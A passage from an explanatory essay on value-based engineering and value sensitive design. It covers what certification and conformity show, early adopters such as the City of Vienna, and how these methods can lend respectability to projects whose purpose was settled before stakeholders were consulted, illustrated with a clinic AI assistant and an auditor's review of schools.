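- It turns these values into requirements and checks them with stakeholders, keeping a record of which value each requirement serves.
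- It identifies what could prevent the system from meeting the requirements and designs ways to reduce those risks.

As it works, the team also has to keep people informed about what it is doing and why. In value-based engineering, teams identify values by asking questions from the three ethical theories that Bednar and Spiekermann tested on students, and they add the perspective of the local culture. They use a relatively simple threat analysis for low-risk systems and a more detailed assessment for high-risk ones.

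Conformity is good evidence for the auditor's first two checks, because the standard requires a record of stakeholders and of the origin of requirements. Conformity shows that an organisation followed a procedure, but not that it ranked the values well or that the finished system serves them. One clinic could put speed first and another attention from a person, and both could have followed the standard. The standard also concentrates on the early stages of a project and gives little guidance on testing prototypes with stakeholders, so a buyer still has to ask for tests in her own setting and for a plan to revise the system.

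A buyer should also check what a certificate covers. Since July 2024, Austria's standards body, Austrian Standards, has certified individuals in value-based engineering. A supplier with a certified employee has someone who knows the procedure, but may not have followed it for the product on sale.

The City of Vienna announced in October 2024 that it would use value-based engineering to improve its online portal for residents, mein.wien, and aimed to have at least one system certified. An Austrian training provider, ibis acam, has used the approach to assess the introduction of new business software, and a European research project has used it to examine cultured meat and seafood. A European Defence Agency white paper recommends it for designing all systems. These examples show that organisations outside computer science departments consider the procedure workable, but plans and recommendations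 are not evidence that it has improved the portal for Vienna's residents.

### When nobody may question the aim

A company can follow every step of a method like value sensitive design and still use it to make a bad project look respectable. For example, it might decide to monitor its employees' typing, then ask them how long to keep the recordings and what colour the warning light should be. It could truthfully say that it had considered their values, though it never asked whether they should be monitored.

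This can happen even when nobody intends to deceive. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues cite research showing that designers often join an AI project after others have settled its purpose and scope. They can influence how the system works but have little say in whether the company builds it. At the clinic, the managers had decided to use an AI assistant to save staff time before the designer spent her week beside the front desk.

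VSD offers little protection against this. In the section on power in Friedman and colleagues' article, Borning and four others acknowledge that VSD's theory and projects have not directly addressed power. Many projects have assumed that existing practices, policies or laws will support "doing the right thing". Borning and colleagues add that researchers have power too, because they choose which stakeholders to hear and what counts as a finding. *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* observes that writers on the three investigations mainly set out what practitioners should aim to achieve. A designer may know what to aim for but lack the authority to do it. For instance, the clinic's designer can't change the supplier's model, however clearly patients explain what they want.

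Defenders of VSD can reply that the method doesn't have to serve whatever aim it is given, because a team is free not to build anything. Friedman and Hendry include this option in their book, and value-based engineering has a principle that an organisation should be willing to give up an investment if it can't resolve the ethical problems.

The reply works for a team that has the power to stop the project. An employee who recommends stopping may be overruled, and a consultant may lose her fee. The principle of giving up an investment is rightly addressed to the organisation, but the organisation also decides whether a problem is serious enough. A buyer can look at its past decisions. A single project that went ahead isn't evidence either way, because going ahead may have been the right decision. But if a company has put 30 projects through the process and never stopped one or changed its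 purpose, the option to refuse probably has little effect in practice.

Work on a fixed aim can still be useful despite the objection. If the clinic is going to use an assistant anyway, it is much better if the assistant recognises a message from someone who is suicidal. The harm comes from presenting such improvements as approval of the whole project.

The auditor therefore asks the first school when it signed its contract and when the interviews took place. The school signed in March, and the designer first spoke to a teacher in May. The auditor writes that teachers and parents could influence how the assistant worked but not whether the school would have one. The schools that hired her have not signed anything yet, so they can still ask their pupils, parents and teachers whether they want it.
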